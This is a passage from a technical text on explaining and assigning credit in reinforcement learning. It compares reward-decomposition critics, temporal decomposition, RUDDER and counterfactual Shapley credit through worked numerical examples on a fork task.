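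A state-value critic trained on the policy's own runs evaluates the actions the policy took. Training an action-value critic requires choosing a next action to evaluate, which in Q-learning is the action with the highest estimated value. When separate heads predict the reward from each source, this could be the action with the highest estimate for one source or the action with the highest sum across sources.

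Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, chose the first. The target for head c is

y_c = r_c + γ max_{a′} Q_c(s′, a′)

so each head learns the most that an agent could get from its source alone. The agent itself takes the action with the highest sum. Van Seijen and colleagues wanted faster learning rather than explanations. In one test, an agent had to collect five fruits scattered over ten possible places on a grid. They gave each place its own head, which in principle needed only the agent's position and whether that fruit was there. The agent learned much better than a standard DQN agent with the same network.

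Russell and Zimdars had already shown that this kind of learning can make an agent behave suboptimally, and van Seijen and colleagues accepted that drawback. Suppose the agent in the fork example starts one step before A, where it can either take a guaranteed 8 points and stop or walk on to A for no immediate reward. Walking on is worth 0.9 × 6.67 = 6.00, so the agent should take the 8 points. But heads trained this way give A a value of 12.90, the unattainable total from the earlier example with separate learners. The estimated value of walking on is then 0.9 × 12.90 = 11.61, so the agent passes up the 8 points.

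Van Seijen and colleagues tried a second target in which every head evaluates the same policy, which picks actions at random. These heads sum exactly to that policy's value, and they gave the better results in the fruit task. But they would be wrong in a different way as an explanation of the trained agent, because they predict the random policy's rewards instead of the agent's. At A, the random policy turns right half the time, so the coin head would output 2.71 for coins that the trained agent never collects.

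The remedy is to choose one next action for all the heads. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets out the two rules side by side: the earlier one maximises each Q_c separately, while an algorithm called RD² uses

a′ = argmax_a Σ_c Q_c(s′, a)

for every head. For agents with a separate policy network, *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes the next action from that network. In the fork, either rule gives 1.00, 6.48, −0.81 and 0 once learning has converged.

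Using heads for explanation goes back to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, a 2019 workshop paper by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues. They compare two actions by the difference in each component, then look for a "minimum sufficient explanation", a small set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Going left at A has advantages of 6.48 from the chest and 1.00 from the key, and disadvantages of 0.81 from the trap and 5.42 in lost coins, 6.23 in total. The chest alone outweighs the disadvantages, so "because of the chest" is a sufficient explanation, and the key can be left out.

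Some later work did not keep all the heads on one policy. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained driving and Pac-Man agents with the 2017 rule and showed people a bar for each head, presented as the reward the agent expected. The bars helped participants work out which rewards each agent prioritized. This is good evidence that the bars help people rank an agent's priorities, but participants did not have to predict which rewards the agent would receive. One step before A, such a display would show 5.83 for the chest and 4.88 for the coins, even though no single run can collect both.

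### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the agent's own critic and train additional networks beside it, which they call influence predictors. There is one for each reward source, and in their general method its target is

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max_{a′} U_c(s′, a′)

The absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, so a high output near a staircase means that the stairs matter there. The maximum is again separate for each source. At the fork, the four predictors would give 1.00 for the key, 6.48 for the chest, 0.81 for the trap and 5.42 for the coins:

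| Source | Component value | Each head maximises its own source | Influence predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chest | 6.48 | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| Trap | −0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Coins | 0 | 5.42 | 5.42 |
| Sum | 6.67 | 12.90 | 13.71 |

Restoring the minus sign on the trap lowers the last sum only to 12.09. Most of the excess over 6.67 comes from the coins, which the agent never picks up. (The predictors learn from the agent's experience, so the figure of 5.42 assumes that the agent tried the right-hand path often enough during training.)

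For penalties, taking the absolute value and the maximum produces something close to a worst case. Suppose a pit beside the corridor carried a penalty of 20, and the trained agent always walked past it. The pit's component value at A would be 0, but its influence would be 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is what an agent would earn by jumping in on purpose if the penalty were a reward. A user may need the warning that the route passes a pit, but the 18 isn't part of the agent's value.

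Alabdulkarim and colleagues first tested the predictors in a small grid world with a goal and dangerous objects. The action with the highest predicted value, after subtracting penalties, matched the agent's action 72 percent of the time. A classifier trained on the predictors' outputs reached 76 percent. Agreement rose to 83 percent in states where at least one predictor's output was above a threshold. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the predictors used a discount factor of 0.5 and the agent used 0.99. At the fork, a discount factor of 0.5 would make the coins worth 3.5 and the chest 2.0, reversing their order.

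The explanations were still useful to people. Of the participants who read them, 86 percent correctly predicted the agent's next two choices, compared with 55 percent of those who received no explanation. They also did better than participants who read either of two other kinds of explanation, but those differences were not statistically significant.

A second test used a game based on Minecraft. The predictors were 15 PPO critics trained on the agent's own runs with the agent's discount factor. Over nine runs, their signed sum differed from the agent's value estimate by only about 3 percent. This is expected in theory, because a critic of this type estimates the rewards that follow from the agent's actual behaviour and has no maximum in its target. Without the maximum, taking an absolute value only changes the sign, which the investigator can undo. The close match confirms the total but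 is little evidence that the 15 individual shares are correct.

### SAC-D

MacGlashan and colleagues extended component heads to agents with continuous actions, such as the force on each joint of a robot. To adapt an existing algorithm, they give the action-value network one output per reward component, apply the algorithm's usual update to each output with that component's reward, and sum the outputs to improve the policy. Applying this method to soft actor-critic (SAC) gives SAC-D. Every head evaluates the same next action, drawn from the policy.

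A naive version of SAC-D, which applied the recipe directly, did clearly worse than SAC on eight standard control tasks. The cause was SAC's safeguard against overestimation. A policy trained to favor actions with high estimates will also favor those whose estimates are too high by accident, and TD learning then spreads these errors to other states. SAC therefore trains two networks and uses the lower of their estimates as the target. The naive version of SAC-D took the lower estimate for each head separately.

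Suppose that the two networks give these estimates for going left at A:

| | Key | Chest | Trap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1.0 | 6.9 | −1.1 | 6.8 |
| Network 2 | 1.1 | 6.3 | −0.7 | 6.7 |
| Lower value for each head | 1.0 | 6.3 | −1.1 | 6.2 |

The bottom row's total is lower than either network's because it combines the most pessimistic parts of both, and more heads give more chances for this to happen. SAC-D instead takes all the heads from the network with the lower total, here 1.1, 6.3 and −0.7. The policy exploits only errors in the total, so the safeguard should apply to the total. The heads also remain a set of estimates that one network produced.

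The second change deals with conflicts between heads in the shared trunk, where an update that reduces one head's error may increase another's. CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) reweights the heads' updates so that the head that benefits least improves as much as possible. With both changes, SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC overall but trained much more slowly. On a difficult walking task, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D without CAGrad ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26.

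CAGrad made the largest difference on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where SAC-D without it did far worse than SAC. Episodes in Ant rarely end early, but when one does, all future rewards and penalties stop at once. If the predicted forward reward were 50 and the predicted energy penalty −30, an unexpected ending would leave a single critic with an error of 20, or 400 when squared. Separate heads would have errors of 50 and 30, whose squares add up to 3,400. MacGlashan and colleagues found very large critic losses of this kind in Ant. Removing early endings from the task made the gap between SAC-D and SAC much smaller.

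Separate predictions let an engineer see errors that would be hidden in a total. In Lunar Lander, the crash penalty can never be positive, but once the agent had learned to land, the head that predicts this penalty wavered around zero and sometimes predicted a positive value. Capping the head's target at zero fixed the sign without changing how well the agent flew.

After touchdown, the landing head's prediction stayed flat while the actual discounted return kept rising. The problem was in the agent's input. The simulator gives the landing reward only after many steps in which the input doesn't change, so the critic could not predict how soon the reward would come. MacGlashan and colleagues added a counter for the time since the craft stopped moving. In newly trained value models, the average error over the last 25 steps then fell from 5.61 to 1.05. With a single output, an engineer would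 have seen an error in the total without knowing which of nine terms caused it.

### One output per time step

A critic can also separate its prediction by time, as Towers and colleagues do in Temporal Reward Decomposition. Their network has N + 1 outputs for each action: the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps, and the total expected discounted reward after those steps. With N = 3, the correct vector for going left at A is [1.00, 0, 5.67, 0].

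The program builds the training target from the next state's vector, shifted by one place because a reward two steps from the corridor is three steps from A. The corridor's vector is [0, 6.30, 0, 0]. The program multiplies it by 0.9, moves every entry one place to the right and puts the reward just received in front. Two entries now lie beyond the third step, so the program adds them together to form the last entry, which gives [1, 0, 5.67, 0]. The program chooses the next action whose entries have the highest sum, so all entries describe the same behaviour.

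Each entry has its own squared error. Towers and colleagues also tried an ordinary loss on the sum of the entries, and the network did not learn the correct vector. That loss is the same for [1.00, 0, 5.67, 0] as for any other four numbers that add up to 6.67.

The number of outputs grows with the horizon. To limit this growth, we can have each output cover a group of w steps, so that N outputs reach N × w steps ahead. Six outputs of five steps each cover the same 30 steps as thirty single-step outputs, but they don't show when a reward arrives within each group.

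Towers and colleagues did not train their Atari agents from scratch. They started from published DQN agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, and trained a new network, the student, first on the old agent's stored experience and then on 4 million steps of its own play. An extra term in the loss kept the student's choices close to those of the old agent, its teacher. Training took about seven hours on one GPU, at 248 steps per second against 274 for the ordinary agent. They report scores for students with 25 predicted steps:

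| Game | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores come from a single training seed, so the student's lead may be due to chance, but the new outputs evidently did not harm its play. Across a range of settings with three seeds each, the students came close to their teachers' scores.

For the explanations, they used 40 steps. In one Space Invaders position, the outputs showed a reward about every eight or nine steps. The peaks were sharp at first and broader later, as the timing of each shot became less certain. Every reward in these games counts as 1 after DQN's clipping, so an expected reward of 0.8 at one step can be read as an 80 percent chance of scoring. This reading doesn't work at the fork, where an undiscounted expectation of 7 at the third step could be a certain 7 or a mixture of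 chest and trap. Towers and colleagues suggest combining time steps with reward sources in future work.

Forty steps is also a short window for these agents. Their discount factor is 0.99, so if rewards arrived at a steady rate, the last entry would combine 0.99⁴⁰, or 67 percent, of the estimated value into a single number. Grouping the steps in sixes would extend the same 40 entries to 240 steps and reduce that share to 9 percent.

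### From fixed horizons to event probabilities

Temporal Policy Decomposition, by Ruggeri and colleagues, uses subtraction to get a similar prediction for each time step. It learns a series of values Q_h, each of which counts only the first h steps. Q_h is the immediate outcome plus the discounted value of Q_{h−1} at the next state, where the policy under study chooses the next action. The contribution of step h is the difference between Q_h and Q_{h−1}.

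The outcome can be an event instead of a reward, counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Without discounting, the difference between the values for consecutive horizons is the probability that the event happens at the added step. For opening the chest from A, the values for one, two and three steps are 0, 0 and 0.8, so the chance of opening it at the third step is 0.8. Multiplying this by the reward of 10 and the discount of 0.81 gives the chest's contribution to A's value, 6.48. The trap has its own series of predictions, so this method shows the risk and the reward separately, whereas an expected reward per step combines them.

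Ruggeri and colleagues say they learn fixed-horizon values because the outcome at a single step can't be learned directly from another policy's data. But the shifted target of Towers and colleagues seems to make this possible, since it builds the estimate for each delay from the next state's estimate for a delay one step shorter. Learning each step's prediction directly also avoids subtracting two imperfect estimates, whose errors may add up.

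In their taxi test, Ruggeri and colleagues compared two starting states that differ by one unit of fuel. With 10 units, the taxi most likely picks up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and drops them off at step 9 or 10, with some risk of running out of fuel at step 10 if traffic delays it three times. With 9 units, it refuels first, and the drop-off moves to steps 23 to 29. Two scalar values would show that the second state is worse, but not that the policy has a fuel threshold between 9 and 10 units.

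Training these explainers took 5 million steps for each type of event, ten times as many as training the policy. Ruggeri and colleagues measured the explainers' errors against values computed by dynamic programming, over all states that the policy visited in 10,000 episodes. For the policy's own actions, the mean squared errors correspond to typical errors of 0.002 to 0.022 in probability, and the largest errors were between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event. For actions the policy would not take, errors reached 0.78.

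Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable, and on average they are, but the largest errors matter for rare events with large penalties. Running out of fuel had the smallest mean squared error of the six events, probably because its true probability is close to zero at most steps. With a penalty of 100, its largest error, 0.17, would shift the expected reward at that step by 17 points. Most errors were underestimates, because all values start at zero and the longer horizons learn from the shorter ones, so the explanations are more likely to understate a risk than overstate it.

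### Which critic the parts belong to

Septon and colleagues argue that reward decomposition is more faithful than methods applied after training, because it is part of the agent's own decision model. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses the corresponding terms "intrinsic" for policies that are interpretable by design and "post-hoc" for explanations produced after learning. The argument holds for heads present from the start of training, because the critic computes its estimate only by summing them.

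Unlike a single output, such heads can show whether the critic's extra 1.33 at the fork comes from the chest or the key. If its estimate of 8.0 were the sum of heads at 1.00, 7.37, −0.37 and 0, a comparison with the rollout table would show that the prediction for the key is correct and that the prediction for the chest implies about a 91 percent chance of finding it.

Separate heads identify the rewards that a critic learned from, but not the features it responds to. CoinRun had only one reward source, so a critic with one head per source would have been the same critic that Langosco and colleagues studied, which had a high output at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there.

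A student like those Towers and colleagues trained is a new critic with its own policy. Its entries faithfully describe the student, but they describe the teacher only to the extent that the two agree. Similar scores are weak evidence of agreement, because two agents can earn the same points in different ways.

Predictors fitted to a finished policy are further away still. The taxi explainers use the policy's actions and the environment's outcomes, and the old value table never enters their training. Fitted perfectly at the fork, they would add up to 6.67 and contain no trace of the extra 1.33. They are in effect a learned substitute for rollouts: faster to consult once trained, usable for actions the policy would not take, and subject to errors of their own. (The belief maps of Yau and colleagues learn alongside the value estimate for this reason.)

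It is tempting to close the gap by force and train new heads so that their sum matches the old critic's output. At A this gives one equation, V̂_key + V̂_chest + V̂_trap + V̂_coins = 8.0, with four unknowns. The loss (Σ_c V̂_c − 8.0)² has the same slope with respect to every head, so gradient descent moves all of them by the same amount. Starting from the true components, each head would gain a quarter of 1.33:

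| | Key | Chest | Trap | Coins | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True components | 1.00 | 6.48 | −0.81 | 0 | 6.67 |
| After forcing the sum | 1.33 | 6.81 | −0.48 | 0.33 | 8.00 |

The coins now have a value of 0.33, but the old critic supplies only a total, so it can't justify that share or any other. This calculation treats the heads as free numbers. In a network with a shared trunk, the gap would be divided differently, depending on the architecture and the starting weights, but the division would be no more meaningful. Keeping each head's own TD error in the loss as well only produces a compromise between the two rows, so the information about shares has to come from somewhere other than the old critic.

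### When the rewards have no labels

The same difficulty arises when an environment gives a single unlabelled reward and nobody can change its code. Van Seijen and colleagues note that any reward function can be split in infinitely many ways, so a method that learns the split needs some further principle for choosing one.

Grimm and Singh's *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) tries to split the reward into parts, so that an agent can pursue one without collecting the others. At the fork, this would separate the coins from the rewards on the left-hand path, but not the key from the chest, because an agent that goes for the chest picks up the key on the way. Because the parts depend on what the agent can do, they may not match the sources a designer would name.

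Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this approach needs an environment that can be reset to any state, and propose one that doesn't. Their network predicts a probability distribution for each of two or three partial returns and combines these into a distribution for the total return. Since only the total has to match the data, the network could assign the whole return to one part or divide it in half. An extra term discourages this by lowering the loss when the parts favour different actions.

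In the submarine game Seaquest, one part became large when the submarine surfaced with rescued divers and refilled its oxygen, and the other became large when it shot sharks. An agent that followed only the second part hunted sharks until it ran out of oxygen. The researchers named the parts "divers" and "sharks" by watching the game and matching each part to what was happening on screen. This was fairly easy with two outputs and a game they knew well. In an unfamiliar environment, an investigator would have to test each name, for example by checking whether the part labelled "sharks" stays low in scenes without sharks.

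## Dividing an episode's return among its steps

Separate heads need rewards that someone has labelled by source. Return decomposition starts instead from a single unlabelled total. It divides a finished episode's return among the steps, giving each step a share for raising or lowering the total. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) developed the best-known version, *RUDDER*, to help agents learn faster when a reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. They were not trying to explain value estimates, and their shares measure something different from the component values in the earlier sections.

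### A reward for every change of forecast

RUDDER trains a network to predict the total reward of the whole episode, including rewards already received. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence one step at a time and can store information for later. It makes a new prediction g after every step, and the change in the prediction becomes that step's redistributed reward:

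R_t = g_t − g_{t−1}

Take the fork without discounting, and suppose that an untrained agent goes left or right with equal probability. Going left pays 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 8 on average and going right pays 6, so the correct prediction before the choice is 7. (This 8 is an exact undiscounted average. It equals the critic's discounted estimate of 8.0 only by coincidence.)

| Moment | Prediction, chest run | Change | Prediction, trap run | Change |
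|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 7 | | 7 | |
| After going left and taking the key | 8 | +1 | 8 | +1 |
| After the corridor | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| After the chest room | 11 | +3 | −4 | −12 |

In the chest run, the environment's rewards were 1, 0 and 10. RUDDER replaces them with 1, 0 and 3, and doesn't assign the initial prediction of 7 to any step. If the agent goes right, the prediction falls to 6, a change of −1, and then stays there. Picking up the three coins earns no credit, because the network's prediction already included them.

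The network's last prediction may differ from the actual return because the network is wrong or because the final reward depends on chance events missing from its input. RUDDER therefore adds a correction at the end, equal to the actual return minus the total it has already assigned to steps. If the network's input never included the contents of the chest room, its last prediction would still be 8, and the correction would be +3 or −12.

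The correction makes the total for every episode match the original return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the optimal policies then stay the same, however poor the predictions are. Bad predictions only slow learning. A high score from an agent trained with RUDDER is therefore weak evidence that the network credited the right steps.

### Why no future reward remains

The theory assumes finite episodes with no discounting and all reward given at the end. Rewards that a game gives earlier have to be delayed until then. Without discounting, the delay doesn't change the return, but with γ = 0.9, moving the key's +1 from the first step to the third would reduce it to 0.81. To apply the method to a discounted value, an investigator can first multiply each reward by its discount, counting from the chosen state, and then treat the results as undiscounted rewards.

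Under these assumptions, Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the expected redistributed reward still to come is zero after every step. They prove that this holds exactly when

E[R_{t+1} | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, s_t, a_t] = q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

where q is the action value in the original problem. The average redistributed reward for a step must equal the difference between two successive action values.

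The future reward is the sum of these differences over all later steps. The terms in between cancel, leaving the last action value minus the current one. Since the original problem gives no reward before the end, the current action value is the average of the possible last ones, so the future reward averages zero. At the fork, the expected future reward after going left is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.

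This makes learning easier because the agent can compare two actions by averaging the redistributed reward that immediately follows each one, +1 for left and −1 for right. The gap of 2 is the same as the gap between 8 and 6, but the agent doesn't have to trace it back from the chest room. However, an ideal redistribution leaves no state with any future reward, so the investigator has nothing left to divide.

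### Forecast changes and reward lists

The value of going left, 8, consists of 1 from the key, 8 from the chest and −1 from the trap. RUDDER gets the same 8 by adding a change of 1 to a starting prediction of 7. Its sum shows how the prediction has changed so far, rather than which future rewards make it up. The chest, the largest of those rewards, therefore has no term of its own in RUDDER's sum. When the agent opens the chest and receives 10, RUDDER credits that step with only 3, because the prediction already included an average of 7 from that room.

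The credit for an action also shrinks as the agent becomes more predictable. Once the policy always goes left, the forecast at A is already 8, and going left doesn't change it. The forecasts for a fully trained agent change only in response to random events in the environment. To find out which of the agent's choices matter, an investigator has to include runs in which the agent chooses differently.

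With such runs, return decomposition can credit steps that a rollout table leaves out. Suppose again that the key gives no reward and that the chest room gives none without the key. If the agent takes the key half the time on the left-hand path, the forecast there is 3.5. It rises to 7 when the agent takes the key and falls to 0 when it doesn't, so taking the key is credited with +3.5 despite having no reward of its own. If the agent takes the key in every run, as in the original example, taking it gets no credit.

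Training one return predictor per source would bring the method closer to a list of rewards:

| | Key | Chest | Trap | Coins | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 0.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| After going left | 1 | 8 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| Change | +0.5 | +4 | −0.5 | −3 | +1 |
| After finding the chest | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Change | 0 | +2 | +1 | 0 | +3 |

The row for going left now contains the undiscounted component values, which come from the predictions themselves rather than from the changes in them. The changes show that the choice raised the forecast by only 1 because expected chest reward rose by 4 while expected coin reward fell by 3. In effect, this version is a critic with one head per source that learns from complete returns and also counts rewards already received.

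It would also need more accurate predictions than RUDDER does. An error that is the same at two successive steps cancels in the difference between the two predictions but stays in the list. In one of Arjona-Medina and colleagues' test tasks, the network's predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as a value function when RUDDER had already solved the task.

### When later states explain away the cause

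In the game with the locked chest, the agent's inventory shows the key from pickup until the end of the episode. A network that predicts the final return can therefore detect the key in the last state, without using the step at which the agent took it. Because later states contain enough information for a good prediction, the action that caused the reward gets no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away."

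They address this by feeding the network the differences between successive states. The inventory changes only once, at the pickup, so the network has to store that event to predict the return. In their Atari experiments, the input was the difference between two successive frames together with the current frame, which may partly reintroduce the problem. They also added smaller terms to the training loss that train the network to predict the return at every step and to predict its own output ten steps ahead. Both terms encourage the network to register an important event early. They still attributed RUDDER's poor result in the game Double Dunk to explaining away.

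Differences between predictions are one form of contribution analysis, a general name for methods that state how much each input added to an output. The simplest alternative sets one input to zero and records how far the prediction falls. Integrated gradients instead starts from a neutral input x̃, such as all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. The contribution of input i is

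(x_i − x̃_i) × (average of ∂F/∂x_i along the line)

and the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x̃).

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the network's output. Each neuron passes its share of the output to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed, until the shares reach the inputs. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

To see how these choices affect the credit, suppose a network predicts 10 only if the agent has taken the key (k = 1) and reached the chest (c = 1), so F = 10kc. Setting either input to zero lowers the prediction by 10, so crediting each input with the drop it causes assigns a total of 20 for a reward of 10. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope with respect to k is 10c, which averages 5, and the same holds for c by symmetry, so each input gets 5.

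Now suppose the agent holds two keys and either would open the chest. Setting either one to zero changes nothing, so neither gets credit. Integrated gradients again gives 5 to each. These totals are correct, but nothing in the game requires the equal split, which comes from moving both inputs along a straight line at the same rate.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer differences because the other two methods use the whole sequence. The credit they give an early step therefore depends on what happened later, which makes it a noisier training signal. This matters less when explaining a finished episode, because the investigator can use hindsight.

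### Results with delayed rewards

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small tasks and measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90 percent of the best expected return.

In Grid World, the agent can try to defuse a bomb or run away from it. Visiting the bomb brings 1,000 points with probability 0.5, but only at the end, and each step towards it carries a small penalty. TD learning has to carry the delayed reward back through many states. In The Choice, the agent makes one decision that matters and then moves at random, and all its points arrive at the end. This is hard for Monte Carlo learning because the later random points obscure the decision's effect.

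The Trace-Back task targeted a weakness of reward shaping. The best opening moves, up and then right, lose 50 points immediately but earn 150 at the end of 20 moves, while any other opening earns 50 immediately. RUDDER learned significantly faster than every competitor in all three tasks. Because the researchers built each task around a known weakness of the competing methods, the results show that the mechanism works but do not show how often it would help on other tasks.

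The 52 Atari games are a broader test. RUDDER, added to PPO, learned faster on average in 32 games, while PPO alone was faster in 20. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23, a split that could easily arise by chance between two equally good methods. RUDDER raised the final score in all four games that the researchers had picked out for their delayed rewards (the first four in the table). Some other games, such as Phoenix, improved even more, and there were also large losses:

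| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Phoenix | 46,758 | 190,123 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

In Hero, the researchers attributed the loss to spurious redistributed rewards, meaning credit for steps that had changed nothing.

The RUDDER paper checked its own credits by looking at game frames. In Bowling, RUDDER rewarded the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Venture, the credit grew as the agent approached the treasure, and in Seaquest, RUDDER credited surfacing for oxygen. These placements are plausible, but the paper had no independent measure of the correct amounts. To save time, the Atari version split games into 512-step pieces and used PPO's critic to estimate the reward after each piece, so the critic's errors could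 enter the credits.

### Applying the differences to a trained critic

RUDDER trains its own return predictor, so its credits say little about the critic that an agent already has. But an investigator can apply the same differencing to that critic. At any step, the critic's implied forecast for the whole episode is the reward collected so far plus its estimate of the rest. Without discounting, the change in this forecast over one step is

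r + V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

which is the TD error. With discounting, the change at step t, counted from 0 at the chosen state, is γ^t times the usual TD error.

Suppose that the critic's estimate at the fork is too high by 1.33 because it overrates the chance of finding the chest. Its estimates are then 8.0 at A, 7.78 in the corridor and 8.64 in the chest room. The TD errors for the first two steps are zero. The last one is 10 − 8.64 = 1.36 if the agent finds the chest and −5 − 8.64 = −13.64 if it finds the trap. A perfect critic would estimate 7 in the chest room and have errors of 3 and −12. The positive error is smaller for this critic because it overrates the chance of finding the chest. Averaged over many runs, TD errors also account for the residual, which makes them useful for checking a critic, but they don't show which future rewards make up the 8.0.

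Differences between a critic's estimates can also be misleading where nothing important happened. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn about this for feedforward networks, which estimate each state's value separately, with no memory of the episode. If the true expected return stays the same but two estimates have different errors, the difference between them looks like a contribution. For example, if the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, this would fall to 0.45.

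An LSTM's successive predictions use the same memory, so their errors are usually similar and mostly cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. Many ordinary critics are feedforward networks, which lack this advantage, so an investigator should repeat the measurement over many visits to the same step before treating a small TD error as evidence that something happened there.

### Skill, luck and counterfactual credit

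A forecast can rise because the agent acted well or because it was lucky, and the difference between two forecasts doesn't distinguish these causes. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) introduces a test for this in which the agent's first action chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the agent's last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines this, whatever the agent does.

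If the agent acts at random, the expected return is 0.5 at the start and on either branch, so the first action never changes it. In a winning run, the expected return rises to 1 at the last step, so that step gets +0.5 credit on both branches, although the last action decided the result on only one of them. Li and colleagues found that, of the methods they compared, only their own and the ordinary advantage (the action value minus the state value) gave the last action on the luck branch no credit. Of those two, only their method gave the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch.

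RUDDER can pass part of this test if the result of the coin toss stays hidden until the end of the episode, because the correction at the end then accounts for it. The correction doesn't help when a random event in the middle of an episode changes the states that follow.

Li and colleagues' method replays a finished run in a simulator, replacing some of its actions with actions from a baseline policy. Wherever the state and action are unchanged, the simulator reuses the original outcome, so both runs have the same luck there. The drop in return is the joint contribution of the replaced actions. The method divides this contribution among them using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each action's effect over every order in which the actions could be replaced.

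With the random policy as the baseline, replacing only the first action of a winning run on the skill branch leaves the agent on that branch half the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise sends it to the luck branch, for an average reward of 0.5. The average return therefore falls from 1 to 0.75. Replacing only the last action lowers it to 0.5, and so does replacing both. If we replace the first action first, each action accounts for 0.25 of the drop. In the other order, the last action accounts for the whole 0.5. Averaging the two orders gives 0.125 to the first action and 0.375 to the last. On the luck branch, each action's credit averages zero over the coin's two outcomes.

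At the fork, where only the first action is a real choice, the method gives quite different credits from RUDDER. In a chest run, replacing that action at random keeps the 11 half the time and yields the coins' 6 otherwise, an average of 8.5:

| Run | RUDDER: going left | RUDDER: chest room | Counterfactual: going left | Counterfactual: chest room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | +1 | +3 | +2.5 | 0 |
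| Trap | +1 | −12 | −5 | 0 |

Over many runs, going left averages +1 under both methods. In a single run, the counterfactual method credits the whole effect to the decision that led the agent to the chest room, and none to the step where no decision could have helped. The credit for one run therefore still varies with luck, so only the average measures how good the choice was.

These numbers depend on the baseline. Going left would receive +5 or −10 compared with a policy that always goes right, but zero compared with a trained policy that always goes left. Li and colleagues show the same effect in DoorKey, a small maze where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With a random baseline, the 13 steps of a successful run received almost equal credit. With a baseline that could already walk to the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost none. Under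 both baselines, picking up the key received about as much credit as opening the door, although the pickup gave no reward.

As a training method, the approach helped most when rewards were noisy. In a 100-step version of the skill-and-luck game, several existing methods matched or beat it without added noise, but it beat all of them when every reward had added noise of standard deviation 3. In a second task, the agent had to choose correctly at every step of a chain while a shortcut offered about half the final reward. The approach was the only method that still worked on chains longer than 10 steps. It used fewer episodes than its competitors, but each episode needed 16 extra simulated runs, so it had no advantage in total simulation.

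The method requires a simulator that can return to earlier states. It also assumes that chance events are independent, so the simulator draws new random outcomes whenever the state or action changes. This would be wrong for a game that fixes the contents of the chest room when it generates the level. An agent that entered the room by a different route would find the same contents, but the replay might put a chest where there had been a trap.

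Li and colleagues also rate other methods against five criteria. RUDDER fully meets only one, which requires the credits to add up to the total return. The criteria come from the same framework as Li and colleagues' own method, which meets all five, so the ratings are more useful as a list of differences than as a ranking.

One of the methods they rate is counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which Meulemans and colleagues proposed in 2023. It asks how much an action changes the probability of a particular future reward:

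P(reward | state, action) / P(reward | state) − 1

Under the random policy at the fork, the probability of getting the chest is 0.8 after going left and 0.4 overall, so the chest's coefficient is 0.8/0.4 − 1 = 1. Multiplying this by the reward of 10 and the overall probability of 0.4 gives a contribution of +4. The coins' contribution is −3. These match the changes that the separate return predictors gave above, so COCOA comes closer than RUDDER to linking an action with particular rewards. The contributions add up to the advantage of going left, which is 1, rather than the value of going left, which is 8. In the skill-and-luck test, the first action doesn't change the probability of winning, so COCOA gives it no credit on either branch.

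Synthetic Returns, a 2021 method by Raposo and colleagues, learns how much earlier states contribute to later rewards. Li and colleagues count it and RUDDER among the methods that learn such associations from data and can confuse the agent's influence with chance.

More data of the same kind may not resolve that confusion. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives an example in which a hidden coin determines the agent's action and the reward is always 1. The log would look the same whether one action were half a point better than the other or half a point worse, because it never shows what the other action would have earned under the same coin flip. Restoring the hidden state and trying both actions would show which is better. Zhang therefore argues against using the single word "credit" for both predictive value and causal effect.

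### Return redistribution in language-model training

A language model often writes thousands of tokens before it receives its only reward. GRPO, a widely used training method, gives every token in a response the same credit, so researchers have looked for ways to tell the useful parts from the rest.

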